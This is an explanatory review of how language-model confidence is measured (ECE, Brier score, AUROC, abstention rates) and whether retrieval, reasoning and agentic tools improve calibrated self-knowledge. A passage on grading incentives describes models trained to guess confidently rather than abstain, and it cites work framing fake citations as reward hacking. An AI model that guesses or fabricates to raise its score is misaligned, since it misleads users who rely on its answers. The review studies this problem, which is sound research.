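# Whether retrieval, agentic workflows and reasoning give language models calibrated self-knowledge

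## What calibrated self-knowledge is and how it is measured

A language model takes in text and continues it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It usually answers factual questions fluently, whether or not it learned enough in training to answer them correctly. Researchers in this area use "self-knowledge" to mean a model's ability to tell these two cases apart. A model with this ability can identify its knowledge gaps, the questions it cannot answer correctly from what it has learned and what its input contains. Researchers test for self-knowledge by comparing a number that comes from the model with a record of which answers were right, so they don't need to settle whether the model has an inner life.

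That number is the model's confidence: the probability it gives, in words, numbers or behaviour, that its answer is correct. Calibration is agreement between confidence and the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the example of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 each, of which 80 should turn out right. They write perfect calibration as

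$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1,}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the correct answer and $\hat{P}$ the confidence.

Calibration is defined over groups of answers, so a model can be perfectly calibrated even if its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a model that always predicts with confidence 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. This model lacks discrimination, which is how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, regardless of how high the confidence is. Discrimination is also possible without calibration, as when a weather forecaster says there is a 20% chance of rain before every dry day and a 40% chance before every wet day.

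Current models show both patterns in milder form. *EarthRecord* (2026), a test of agents that answer questions about land change from satellite records, collected a confidence score with each answer. On questions that the models could compute from recorded variables, Google's Gemini 3 Flash had an average confidence of 0.94 and was right 91.8% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 had an average confidence of 0.71, which was much too low, since it was right 95.9% of the time. But over the whole question set, Sonnet's confidence was better at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones. Its confidence was higher for a random correct answer than for a random wrong one 84% of the time, compared with 67% for Gemini.

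Developers and users often expect retrieval, agentic workflows and reasoning to give a model self-knowledge more or less as a by-product. Retrieval means fetching documents when a question is asked and adding them to the model's input before it answers. In the formal description in *NOVA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a retriever takes the question and a collection of texts and returns a few passages, and the model then produces an answer and a confidence from the question and those passages.

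A chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. Developers train reasoning models to write long chains of thought. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes how models use them to explore alternatives, verify their answers and backtrack. A model's reasoning budget is how much of this text it may write.

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a search engine and reacting to what they return. Its trajectory is the full record of its steps on one task. Confidence matters more for an agent than in a chat, because the system may use it to decide whether to act, ask the user or stop.

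None of retrieval, agentic workflows or reasoning can remove every kind of uncertainty. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish uncertainty that comes from the question, for instance because it is ambiguous, from uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge. Better documents can reduce only the second kind, and the usual measures of calibration do not distinguish between them.

### Four ways to obtain a confidence

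The easiest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask the model to state it. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to give an answer together with a confidence level, such as "90% confidence" or "high confidence", and the levels were well calibrated. To their knowledge, no model had done this before. Measuring this verbalised confidence requires only sending a prompt and reading the reply. Few other methods work on many commercial systems. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Reasoning about Uncertainty* that leading closed reasoning models generally do not expose the internal numbers that other methods use.

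The confidence a model states depends heavily on how it is asked. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, put the same questions to five small Qwen2.5 models in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, and a choice between answering and passing. If the formats measured the same underlying quantity, they should rank the questions in much the same order, but the rank correlations were 0.13, 0.25 and −0.07. These models are weak by 2026 standards and larger ones may be more consistent, but findings about stated confidence always depend partly on the prompt.

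A second way to measure a model's confidence is to use its token probabilities. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. Length alone makes this product smaller, so researchers often rescale it by the number of tokens. The method requires open weights or an interface that returns the probabilities. Paraphrases are also a problem, because the probability is split between correct answers such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Ni (2024), in *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, found that models' stated confidence was consistently higher than their token probabilities, and that the token probabilities agreed more closely with what the models got right.

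Consistency-based confidence comes from running the model repeatedly on one question and counting how often it gives the same answer. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, draw $m$ answers $r_1, \dots, r_m$, take the most common one, $\bar{r}$, and compute

$$\text{Agree}(\bar{r}) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}(r_i = \bar{r}),$$

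where the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. They use 16 samples. This works on closed models too, but the price is 16 answers for every one the user wanted, and with free text somebody or something has to judge whether two answers mean the same. There is also an obvious blind spot: a model that repeats one mistake in all its samples receives a confidence of 1.

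The remaining method uses the network's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing a text. Researchers train a small classifier, usually called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether the model's answer will be correct. They need access to the model's weights and a set of questions for which they know whether the model answered correctly. *No Answer Needed* (2025) and *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) both use activations from before the model starts its answer, so the prediction is based on the question alone.

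In the Qwen2.5 experiments, these measures did not all capture the same quantity. The correlation between raw stated confidence and the probe's output was 0.09. A claim about "the model's confidence" therefore means little unless it specifies the measure used.

### The measures and what each one misses

To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), one sorts the answers into $M$ bins by confidence, say 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on. For each bin $B_m$ one takes the share of correct answers, acc, and the mean confidence, conf. ECE is the average gap between the two, with each bin weighted by its share of the $n$ answers:

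$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

A reliability diagram plots the same bins, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model lies on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence. As Guo and colleagues warn, the diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, so a large departure from the diagonal may reflect only a few answers. Some papers also report the maximum calibration error, the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin, for uses in which the worst case matters more than the average.

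One common weakness of ECE is that it depends on how answers are binned. Ghosh and colleagues report that a probe's ECE on the same 842 questions was 0.050 with 15 bins and 0.034 with 10. Researchers also differ in whether they use bins of equal width or put an equal number of answers in each.

The more serious weakness is that a model can reach an ECE of zero by always giving its overall accuracy as its confidence. ECE is not a proper scoring rule, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) lists as a fault alongside the arbitrary bins. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score only by giving the true probability in each case.

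The Brier score is such a rule. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2.$$

Lower is better, and a model that always says 50% scores 0.25. An error at 90% confidence costs 0.81, while a correct answer at 90% costs 0.01. The score needs no bins, though researchers use them to split it into three parts:

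$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}.$$

Reliability is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, averaged over groups of answers with the same confidence. Resolution is how far the groups' accuracies spread around the overall accuracy, so it is large when high-confidence answers are right more often than low-confidence ones. Uncertainty is $a(1-a)$, where $a$ is the overall accuracy, so it does not depend on confidence.

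The split explains how ECE and the Brier score can rank the same signals in opposite order. Ghosh and colleagues compared stated confidence with agreement among ten samples, after recalibrating both. Stated confidence had about half the ECE (0.033 against 0.068, with 10 bins), but it also had half the resolution (0.032 against 0.064) and a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147). The models were right on only 28% of these questions, and the recalibrated stated confidence stayed close to that figure, much like the forecaster who used the yearly average.

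Brier scores also mislead when accuracy differs between the things being compared, because the uncertainty term shrinks towards zero as a model approaches always right or always wrong. A model that is always wrong and always gives 40% confidence has an ECE of 0.40 but a Brier score of only 0.16. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), a study of calibration across languages, reports a similar case. LLaMA-3's answers in Chinese were mostly wrong, and its ECE there was the worst of any language (0.42), but its Brier score was nearly the best outside English (0.20).

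Discrimination on its own has a separate measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The name comes from a way of drawing it, but the meaning is simple. It is the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(c^{+} > c^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(c^{+} = c^{-}),$$

where $c^{+}$ is the confidence of the correct answer and $c^{-}$ that of the wrong one. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) puts it as a bet that the correct answer of the two carries the higher confidence: AUROC is how often one wins. At 0.5 the confidence is no better than a coin flip, and at 1 it always ranks the pair correctly.

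AUROC depends only on how a model's confidence ratings rank its answers. A model that gives 99% confidence when it is right and 98% when it is wrong has an AUROC of 1, although its ratings are useless as probabilities. Tied ratings are another problem. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), small models gave the top rating on 87–97% of questions, so their AUROC of 0.53 to 0.68 depended on the few answers with lower ratings.

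Some papers replace AUROC with meta-d′, a measure from the psychology of perception. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) choose a confidence threshold, such as 0.9, and calculate what share of correct answers and what share of wrong answers fall above it. They convert both shares to standard normal scores and subtract the score for wrong answers from the score for correct ones. A result of zero means that confidence carries no information about correctness. They also divide the result by a score for the task itself, to make hard and easy question sets comparable.

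### A model that always says 90%

Suppose a model gives 90% confidence for every answer but gets only half of a set of questions right. Then a change, perhaps adding a search engine, raises its accuracy on the same questions to 85%, while its stated confidence stays at 90%. All its answers fall in one bin, so its calibration error is the difference between 90% and its accuracy.

| | 50% correct | 85% correct |
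|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 | 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05 |
| Brier score | 0.50 × 0.01 + 0.50 × 0.81 = 0.41 | 0.85 × 0.01 + 0.15 × 0.81 = 0.13 |
| Reliability part | 0.40² = 0.16 | 0.05² = 0.0025 |
| Resolution part | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertainty part | 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25 | 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Calibration error fell to an eighth of its earlier value and the Brier score to less than a third, but only because accuracy rose towards the model's constant stated confidence of 90%. The AUROC is still 0.5 and the resolution still zero, which means the model's confidence does not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. If accuracy kept rising to 95%, ECE would fall to zero and then climb back to 0.05, again with no change in the model's self-knowledge.

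Retrieval, reasoning and tools are all meant to raise accuracy. If a model's confidence stays fixed at a high level, raising its accuracy should also lower its ECE, so a drop in ECE after adding one of them is not by itself evidence of self-knowledge. For the same reason, published calibration figures depend on how hard the questions are.

Many real models come close to this extreme. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) found that models mostly gave confidences between 80% and 100%, in multiples of five. Yoon and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, put more than 80% of its trivia answers in two of ten confidence bins, those centred on 85% and 95%. Newer models show the same pattern. Dai and Wang asked for whole numbers from 0 to 100, and the six main models in their study each used between 15 and 28 of the 101 values. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence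 of 100 on 68.4% of questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 gave 95 most often and was right on 85% of those questions. When answers cluster on two or three values, most ECE bins are empty or nearly empty, and moving a bin boundary slightly can put many answers in a different bin.

Models differ in how often they report high confidence. In *EarthRecord*, Gemini 3 Flash reported confidence of at least 0.9 in 89.1% of its runs, while Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 1.9% and was right every time. A stated 0.9 evidently means different things from different models, so applying the same cut-off to both will produce very different behaviour.

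### Kadavath and colleagues and the probability that "I know"

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from Anthropic, is the basis for much of the later work. It tested models of up to 52 billion parameters, most of them trained only to predict text. On multiple-choice questions, the largest models assigned well-calibrated probabilities to the letters labelling the options. This format avoids the paraphrase problem because each letter is a single token. It also makes the task easier, since the model only has to compare the given options. Calibration got much worse when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above".

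They then defined two quantities that are still in use. The first, P(True), measures the model's confidence in a particular answer. The model proposes an answer, then judges whether it is true or false, and P(True) is the probability it assigns to "True". Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) stayed near 50% and was poorly calibrated, but including twenty examples improved it considerably.

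P(IK), the probability that "I know", is estimated from the question alone, before the model gives an answer. To train it, the researchers had the model answer each question 30 times. If 20 answers were right, they included the question in the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". They added an extra output to the network and trained the whole model to predict these labels, so that the output would approximate the share of correct answers.

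On held-out trivia questions, P(IK) was well calibrated, with an AUROC of 0.86 and a Brier score of 0.15. It transferred unevenly to other kinds of question. A version trained only on trivia reached an AUROC of 0.93 on arithmetic, but its Brier score was 0.19. Adding arithmetic and other tasks to the training data raised the AUROC to 0.99 and lowered the Brier score to 0.04. So the trivia-trained model could already rank arithmetic problems well, but its probabilities were too high or too low overall. On a story-completion task, both its ranking and its probabilities were poor, with an AUROC of 0.61 and a Brier score of 0.43, which is worse than the score for saying 50% every time.

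A model's P(IK), its estimated probability that it knows the answer, could reflect self-knowledge or just which questions are hard for everybody. "Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" raises this doubt and tests it with two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, trained on different data. On trivia questions that only A answered correctly, the average P(IK) was 0.46 for A and 0.41 for B. On those that only B answered correctly, it was 0.41 for A and 0.48 for B. Some of the signal is therefore specific to the model, but the differences are small, and general difficulty probably accounts for most of the signal.

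The doubt remains. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's sampled answers would disagree. In 9 of 11 factual test sets, a simple classifier that counted the words in the question did as well as the probe on the earliest informative layer.

One of the 2022 experiments measured how P(IK) changes when the model is given a relevant document, as in retrieval. The 52-billion-parameter model's P(IK) was 18% when it was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. It rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question, although the researchers had trained P(IK) only on questions without added text. Average P(IK) over many trivia questions also rose, and it rose more with short articles than with long ones. On mathematics problems, good hints raised P(IK) most and irrelevant hints lowered it, but hints that led to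 a wrong answer still raised it somewhat. Higher confidence after reading a document is justified only to the extent that accuracy also rises, and average P(IK) doesn't show whether it did.

### Why abstention needs two rates

Confidence becomes useful when someone acts on it. The simplest action is abstention, which means declining to answer, for instance by saying "I don't know". A refusal rate alone provides almost no information about self-knowledge, because a model that refuses 30% of questions may have picked out the 30% it would get wrong or refused at random.

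Zhou and colleagues therefore divide questions into those a model should answer, because it tends to get them right, and those it should refuse. They compute

$$\text{proper refusal rate} = \frac{\text{refusals among questions it should refuse}}{\text{all questions it should refuse}}$$

$$\text{over-refusal rate} = \frac{\text{refusals among questions it should answer}}{\text{all questions it should answer}}$$

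A model that refuses every question has a proper refusal rate of 1, but its over-refusal rate is also 1. Refusing 30% of questions at random gives 0.3 on both. Self-knowledge appears as a gap between the two rates, so a high proper refusal rate is not enough to show it. The model that always reports 90% confidence has no gap, because any confidence cut-off makes it either answer everything or refuse everything.

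The division between questions a model should answer and questions it should refuse is a matter of judgement. Zhou and colleagues sort questions by how often a model's repeated answers are correct, and near the cut-off the model will sometimes answer a "should refuse" question correctly or a "should answer" question incorrectly.

When a model should abstain depends on the penalty for a mistake. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses $c$ points and a pass earns nothing, then answering with a probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p - c(1-p)$, which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $c/(1+c)$. Ghosh and colleagues set $c$ to 2, so their models should have answered whenever they were more than two-thirds sure. But when the models stated a confidence of 90 or higher, they passed on the same question 26.8% of the time. Their stated confidence did not match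 their behaviour, so a study that records only one of the two may reach a different conclusion from a study that records the other.

Most benchmarks set $c$ to zero. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, drawing on earlier work by Kalai and colleagues, point out that "I don't know" then earns the same score as a wrong answer, so guessing instead of abstaining can raise a model's score but never lower it. They also reviewed nine recent technical reports and model cards, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All nine gave results on dozens of benchmarks, but the reviewers found no calibration figure in any of the nine documents.

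## What theory says more information should do to confidence

Documents, tool results and written reasoning all give a model more text before it answers. Statistics has a precise result about how extra information should change a forecast, which provides a standard for judging the models. The result assumes that the forecast is about the same event before and after the new information, but a language model's confidence often doesn't meet that condition.

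### When the answer stays fixed

Suppose a model gives its proposed answer a 60% chance of being correct. It then reads a document, which raises its confidence in that answer to 90% in half the cases and lowers it to 30% in the other half. If all these figures are calibrated, the expected Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 before reading. After reading, it is 0.09 in half the cases and 0.21 in the other half, or 0.15 on average.

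The score improves for any choice of numbers. Let $p$ be the calibrated confidence before reading and $Q$ the calibrated confidence afterwards. The expected Brier score of a calibrated confidence $p$ is $p(1-p)$, and $Q$ averages out at $p$, so

$$E[Q(1-Q)] = p(1-p) - \text{Var}(Q).$$

The variance cannot be negative, and it is zero only if the document never changes the confidence. In the example it is 0.3² = 0.09, which equals the improvement.

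Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The Role of the Information Set for Forecasting*, prove the general version for strictly proper scoring rules. They call a forecast ideal if it equals the true probability given the information available. An ideal forecast has an expected score at least as good as that of any forecast made from only part of the same information. Intuitively, a forecaster can ignore a useless document and keep the old number. So if a model's Brier score for fixed answers gets worse after it reads documents, the model has misused them.

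This holds only on average. If the answer is correct and the document lowers the model's confidence from 60% to 30%, the squared error on that question rises from 0.16 to 0.49, even if the model updated correctly on the document. A worse score on a handful of questions may therefore be due to chance.

Real models are rarely ideal forecasters, and the guarantee does not hold for miscalibrated ones. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) points out that there is no general rule for how a score will rank such forecasters, even if one has all the other's information and more. An overconfident model with a search engine may score worse than a cautious model without one.

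The average of $Q$ also has to equal $p$ for a rational forecaster, because a predictable rise in confidence should already be part of today's confidence. Statisticians call this the martingale property. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, use it to test chains of thought. A separate judge model rates how strongly the text supports a proposition at the start and at the end of the reasoning, and the researchers fit

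$$\Delta b = \beta_1 b_{\text{prior}} + \beta_0 + \epsilon,$$

where $b_{\text{prior}}$ is the first rating and $\Delta b$ the change. For a rational reasoner the slope $\beta_1$ is zero. It is positive if strong initial beliefs tend to grow stronger and weak ones weaker. He and colleagues found positive slopes across many models and prompts, on forecasts of events, contested opinions from a Reddit forum, and acceptance decisions for conference papers. A positive slope could also mean that the models were correcting first impressions that were too timid. But where the outcomes were known, higher slopes went with worse Brier scores, which fits entrenchment better.

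### When the answer changes

A model's confidence normally refers to whatever answer it ends up giving. Suppose a model first answers that a bridge opened in 1931, with 40% confidence, then reads a document and answers 1937, with 90% confidence. Its reported confidence has risen by 50 points, but its confidence in its first answer has fallen sharply. The 40% and the 90% are probabilities of different events, so the theorem does not apply to them.

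More information can worsen the Brier score without harming calibration. If a perfectly calibrated model gives every answer the same confidence, its Brier score consists only of the uncertainty term, $a(1-a)$, where $a$ is its accuracy. If documents raised this model's accuracy from 30% to 50% and it stayed perfectly calibrated, its score would worsen from 0.21 to 0.25.

An ideal forecaster can show the same pattern. If the likeliest of many possible answers has a 30% chance, and a document then narrows them to two equally likely ones, the forecaster knows far more, but its expected Brier score for the chosen answer worsens from 0.21 to 0.25. A Brier score computed over all the candidate answers would improve, as Holzmann and Eulert's theorem requires, but the usual measures for language models score only the chosen answer.

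Switching answers also makes confidence rise predictably. Suppose the first example has just two candidates, at 60% and 40%. After reading, the model is equally likely to have 90% or 30% confidence in the first candidate. If its confidence falls to 30%, it switches to the other candidate, which now stands at 70%. Its confidence in its current answer averages 80%, up from 60%, and its accuracy rises by the same amount. So a general rise in confidence after retrieval is not in itself a sign of overconfidence. To keep the event fixed, researchers can ask again for the model's confidence in its original answer after it has read the documents.

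### What documents, reasoning and tools can reveal

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give two examples of errors that call for different remedies. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Reasoning can't produce a birthday, but a document could supply it. They also asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials the model answered 2 or 3. A search engine would help little with this question, but the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and got the correct answer, 1.

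Documents bring in facts from outside the model, but failing to find something is weak evidence that it does not exist. Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and a search would find support for it 60% of the time if it is true and never if it is false. An empty search then lowers the probability to 0.20/0.70, or about 29%. If the search would find support for a true claim only 10% of the time, the probability falls only to 47%. How far confidence should fall therefore depends on how thorough the search was, which the model also has to estimate. Some questions have no findable answer, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the Kalai paper, gives this as the reason that no amount of search or reasoning will bring accuracy to 100%.

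A chain of thought brings in no outside facts. An ideal forecaster has already drawn every conclusion that follows from its information, so it would gain nothing from writing them down. Real models do gain, because a written derivation can expose a contradiction or a step that rests on a guess. There is much less to check when a model is recalling a fact. The same network produces both the guess and the argument for it, so the argument does not independently confirm the guess.

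The value of a tool's output depends on whether a wrong answer would have led to a different output. Suppose an agent's program has a 50% chance of being correct and passes a test that every correct program passes. If only 10% of wrong programs would pass, the probability that the program is correct rises to 91%. If 90% would pass, it rises only to 53%. Tests that an agent writes itself are often closer to the second case, because an agent that misreads the task can make the same mistake in both the program and the tests. Search results have a similar problem when several pages repeat one source.

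### Confidence before and after reasoning

A reasoning model can report its confidence as soon as it has read the question, or once it has an answer. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, treat these as estimates of two different quantities. With $x$ for the question, $z$ for the chain of thought, $\hat{y}$ for the answer and $c = 1$ if that answer is correct, they are

$$p_{\text{before}} = P(c = 1 \mid x), \qquad p_{\text{after}} = P(c = 1 \mid x, z, \hat{y}).$$

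Before reasoning, a model's confidence should equal the share of its possible attempts at the question that would succeed. If six attempts in ten succeed, the right confidence is 0.6, even before an attempt that fails. After reasoning, confidence applies to one particular attempt. A perfect judge would assign 1 to the six successes and 0 to the four failures, which lowers the Brier score from 0.24 to zero. In Anthropic's 2022 study, P(IK) corresponds to confidence before reasoning and P(True) to confidence after it.

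Both figures refer to the same event, a correct answer on this attempt, so the value-of-information result applies. The later figure should score at least as well as the earlier one, and over many attempts at one question their averages should agree. The result gives no such guarantee for comparisons between a model that reasons and one that answers at once, because the two may give different answers. Finlay and colleagues conclude that training should compare the earlier figure with the share of successful attempts and the later one with the outcome of the single attempt.

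### Why step confidences do not simply multiply

An agent can report confidence at every step of a task. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) defines the quantity to estimate as the probability that the whole attempt succeeds, given everything that has happened so far. Hathidara considers the alternative, confidence that the current step is correct, ill-defined for long tasks because many different paths can lead to the goal.

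If one does have a confidence for each step, it is tempting to multiply them. Twenty steps at 95% each give 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. The exact rule is

$$P(\text{all } T \text{ steps correct}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(\text{step } t \text{ correct} \mid \text{steps } 1, \dots, t-1 \text{ correct}).$$

The simple product is right only if 0.95 is the chance that each step is correct given that all earlier ones were. Errors are often correlated. If all twenty steps depend on one reading of the request, which is right 95% of the time, and nothing else can go wrong, then all twenty are correct 95% of the time. At the other extreme, each step could fail in a different 5% of runs, so that every run contains an error. A confidence of 0.95 in each of twenty steps is therefore compatible with any probability from 0 to 0.95 that all of them are correct.

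The chance of success can be higher than even the correct joint probability that every step is right, because agents can repair their mistakes. If an agent errs in 5% of steps but fixes four errors out of five, lasting errors remain in 1% of steps. If those errors are independent, the chance of completing 20 steps without one is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. Other errors, such as a fruitless search query, may do no harm.

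An agent can also take sensible steps throughout and still get the wrong result because the user wanted something else. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, gives the example of a request to find a shirt, with no colour or size specified. A single confidence score does not show whether the agent doubts its action or the request, so Matsnev has agents report the two separately. Multiplying step confidences also penalises long runs whatever the agent reports, and Matsnev found that the product largely tracked trajectory length, most clearly in simulated household tasks.

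### Why grading by accuracy rewards guessing

A model may have the information it needs for a good confidence estimate and still answer when it should abstain. Kalai and colleagues trace this to how developers train and grade models.

They begin with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and argue that it produces errors even if the training text contains none. Their proof compares generating statements with the easier task of classifying statements as valid or invalid. Leaving out two correction terms that are small in cases such as birthdays, they show that

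$$\text{rate of generated errors} \gtrsim 2 \times \text{rate of misclassified statements}.$$

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot tell whether a person's birthday is correct unless it has learned it. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

One of the correction terms is small only if the total probability the model assigns to its more likely texts matches how common those texts are in the training data. This is also called calibration, but it is different from having calibrated confidence in an answer. The theorem allows for a later version of the model that says "I don't know" and has well-calibrated confidence in the answers it does give.

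Later training could teach this, but accuracy-only grading discourages it, because a wrong answer scores no lower than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave partial credit at most. The argument applies equally to models with retrieval or reasoning, because guessing still raises the expected score when a search finds nothing. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake, so that answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above $t$.

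Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried this on 4,326 factual questions in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They also tested a safeguard in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers are inconsistent. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered the accuracy of all four models. Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 71% to 61%. When the question included the rule that abstaining earned half a point, equivalent to deducting one point for a mistake, the safeguard raised every model's score.

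The main objection is that incentives can help only if the model has some access to its own uncertainty. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, argue that transformers, the type of network behind these models, have no such access. In their view, a low token probability reflects a lack of similar training text, and a model trained to abstain merely learns another verbal pattern. They conclude that only an external check can prevent false answers, and they report perfect abstention precision for a system that checks a model's claims against a structured database.

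The objection is wrong in this extreme form, because a signal learned from statistical patterns can still predict errors. P(IK) predicted fairly well which trivia questions a model could answer, and the two-answer safeguard cut errors using only the model's own output. But a weaker version is sound. If a model's confidence has an AUROC of 0.5, no penalty can teach it which questions to skip.

The 2026 experiment does not rule out this weaker version. The models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but still too rarely. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored worse without the safeguard than if they had abstained on every question. They may have lacked a good enough signal, or training may have given them a tendency to guess that one instruction could not undo. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that the 2025 analysis names both missing knowledge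 and bad incentives as causes but does not separate them empirically.

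## Comparisons of models with and without step-by-step reasoning

Many developers have released two versions of a model, one that answers with little or no reasoning and one that writes a long chain of thought first. Comparing the two on the same questions is the most direct way to test whether reasoning improves self-knowledge. Three studies from 2025 did this. Reasoning models usually stated better-calibrated confidence, but they declined fewer of the questions they couldn't answer.

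### Stated confidence in four model families

Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with non-reasoning counterparts from the same four families. They compared R1-Distill-Qwen, OR1-Preview and QwQ with Qwen2.5-Instruct, GLM-Z1 with GLM-4, and EXAONE-Deep with EXAONE-3.5. For Qwen3, they compared the same model with its "thinking mode" on and off.

Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets. Two sets contain trivia (TriviaQA and NonambigQA), and the other four contain hard multiple-choice questions, mathematical and non-mathematical, from MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA. The prompt told the model to work out an answer, assess its confidence and then choose one of ten labels, from "Almost no chance" (0–10%) to "Almost certain" (90–100%). Three of the reasoning models rarely assessed their confidence even when told to, so the researchers inserted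 a sentence into the chain of thought that made them do so.

By the researchers' count, the reasoning model was better calibrated in 33 of 36 settings (six models on six question sets). Some of the results, with the ordinary model's figure first:

| Models | Questions | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen | TriviaQA | 0.718 → 0.727 | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.176 → 0.157 | 0.769 → 0.782 |
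| Qwen2.5-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen | SuperGPQA, non-mathematical | 0.333 → 0.401 | 0.431 → 0.245 | 0.416 → 0.305 | 0.522 → 0.537 |
| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | NonambigQA | 0.640 → 0.570 | 0.246 → 0.209 | 0.269 → 0.251 | 0.643 → 0.721 |
| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | SuperGPQA, mathematical | 0.609 → 0.669 | 0.208 → 0.112 | 0.256 → 0.216 | 0.681 → 0.633 |

The trivia results are the most informative because reasoning hardly changes accuracy on trivia, and higher accuracy can lower ECE on its own. GLM-Z1 was less accurate than GLM-4 on NonambigQA, yet did better on all three measures of confidence. On the multiple-choice questions, some of the improvement in ECE comes from higher accuracy. The reasoning models' AUROC on the non-mathematical SuperGPQA questions was only 0.54 to 0.59, so their confidence was a poor guide to which answers were wrong.

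All three exceptions in the researchers' count concern AUROC on multiple-choice questions. Yoon and colleagues found that the ordinary models tended to state 95% confidence when the answer they had worked out was among the options, and 85% when it wasn't and they had to pick the nearest one. The researchers call the resulting advantage in AUROC unearned. That seems harsh, since an answer missing from the options is good evidence of a mistake, and a model that lowers its confidence for this reason is discriminating correctly.

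When the researchers asked for a number instead of a label, the reasoning models still had the higher AUROC in all four families on both trivia sets. But on NonambigQA their advantage in ECE mostly disappeared, and GLM-Z1's ECE was clearly worse than GLM-4's (0.306 against 0.217). The researchers also tested R1-Distill-Qwen with the labels but sampled its text at random instead of always taking the most likely token. Its ECE was still better than Qwen2.5-Instruct's, but its AUROC was very slightly worse. The reasoning model had the better Brier score in all but one of these comparisons.

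### A repeated row in the results

The published accuracy, ECE, Brier score and AUROC for QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode are identical to three decimal places on all six question sets. Two different models would not produce the same 24 figures by chance, so one model's figures are almost certainly a copying error. The October 2025 version of the paper contains the repetition, and the abstract in the NeurIPS conference proceedings still counts 36 settings.

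The Qwen3 figures are probably the wrong ones. Qwen3 in thinking mode has its own figures in the checks with other confidence formats. Its TriviaQA accuracy is 0.742 in both checks, compared with 0.768 in the main results.

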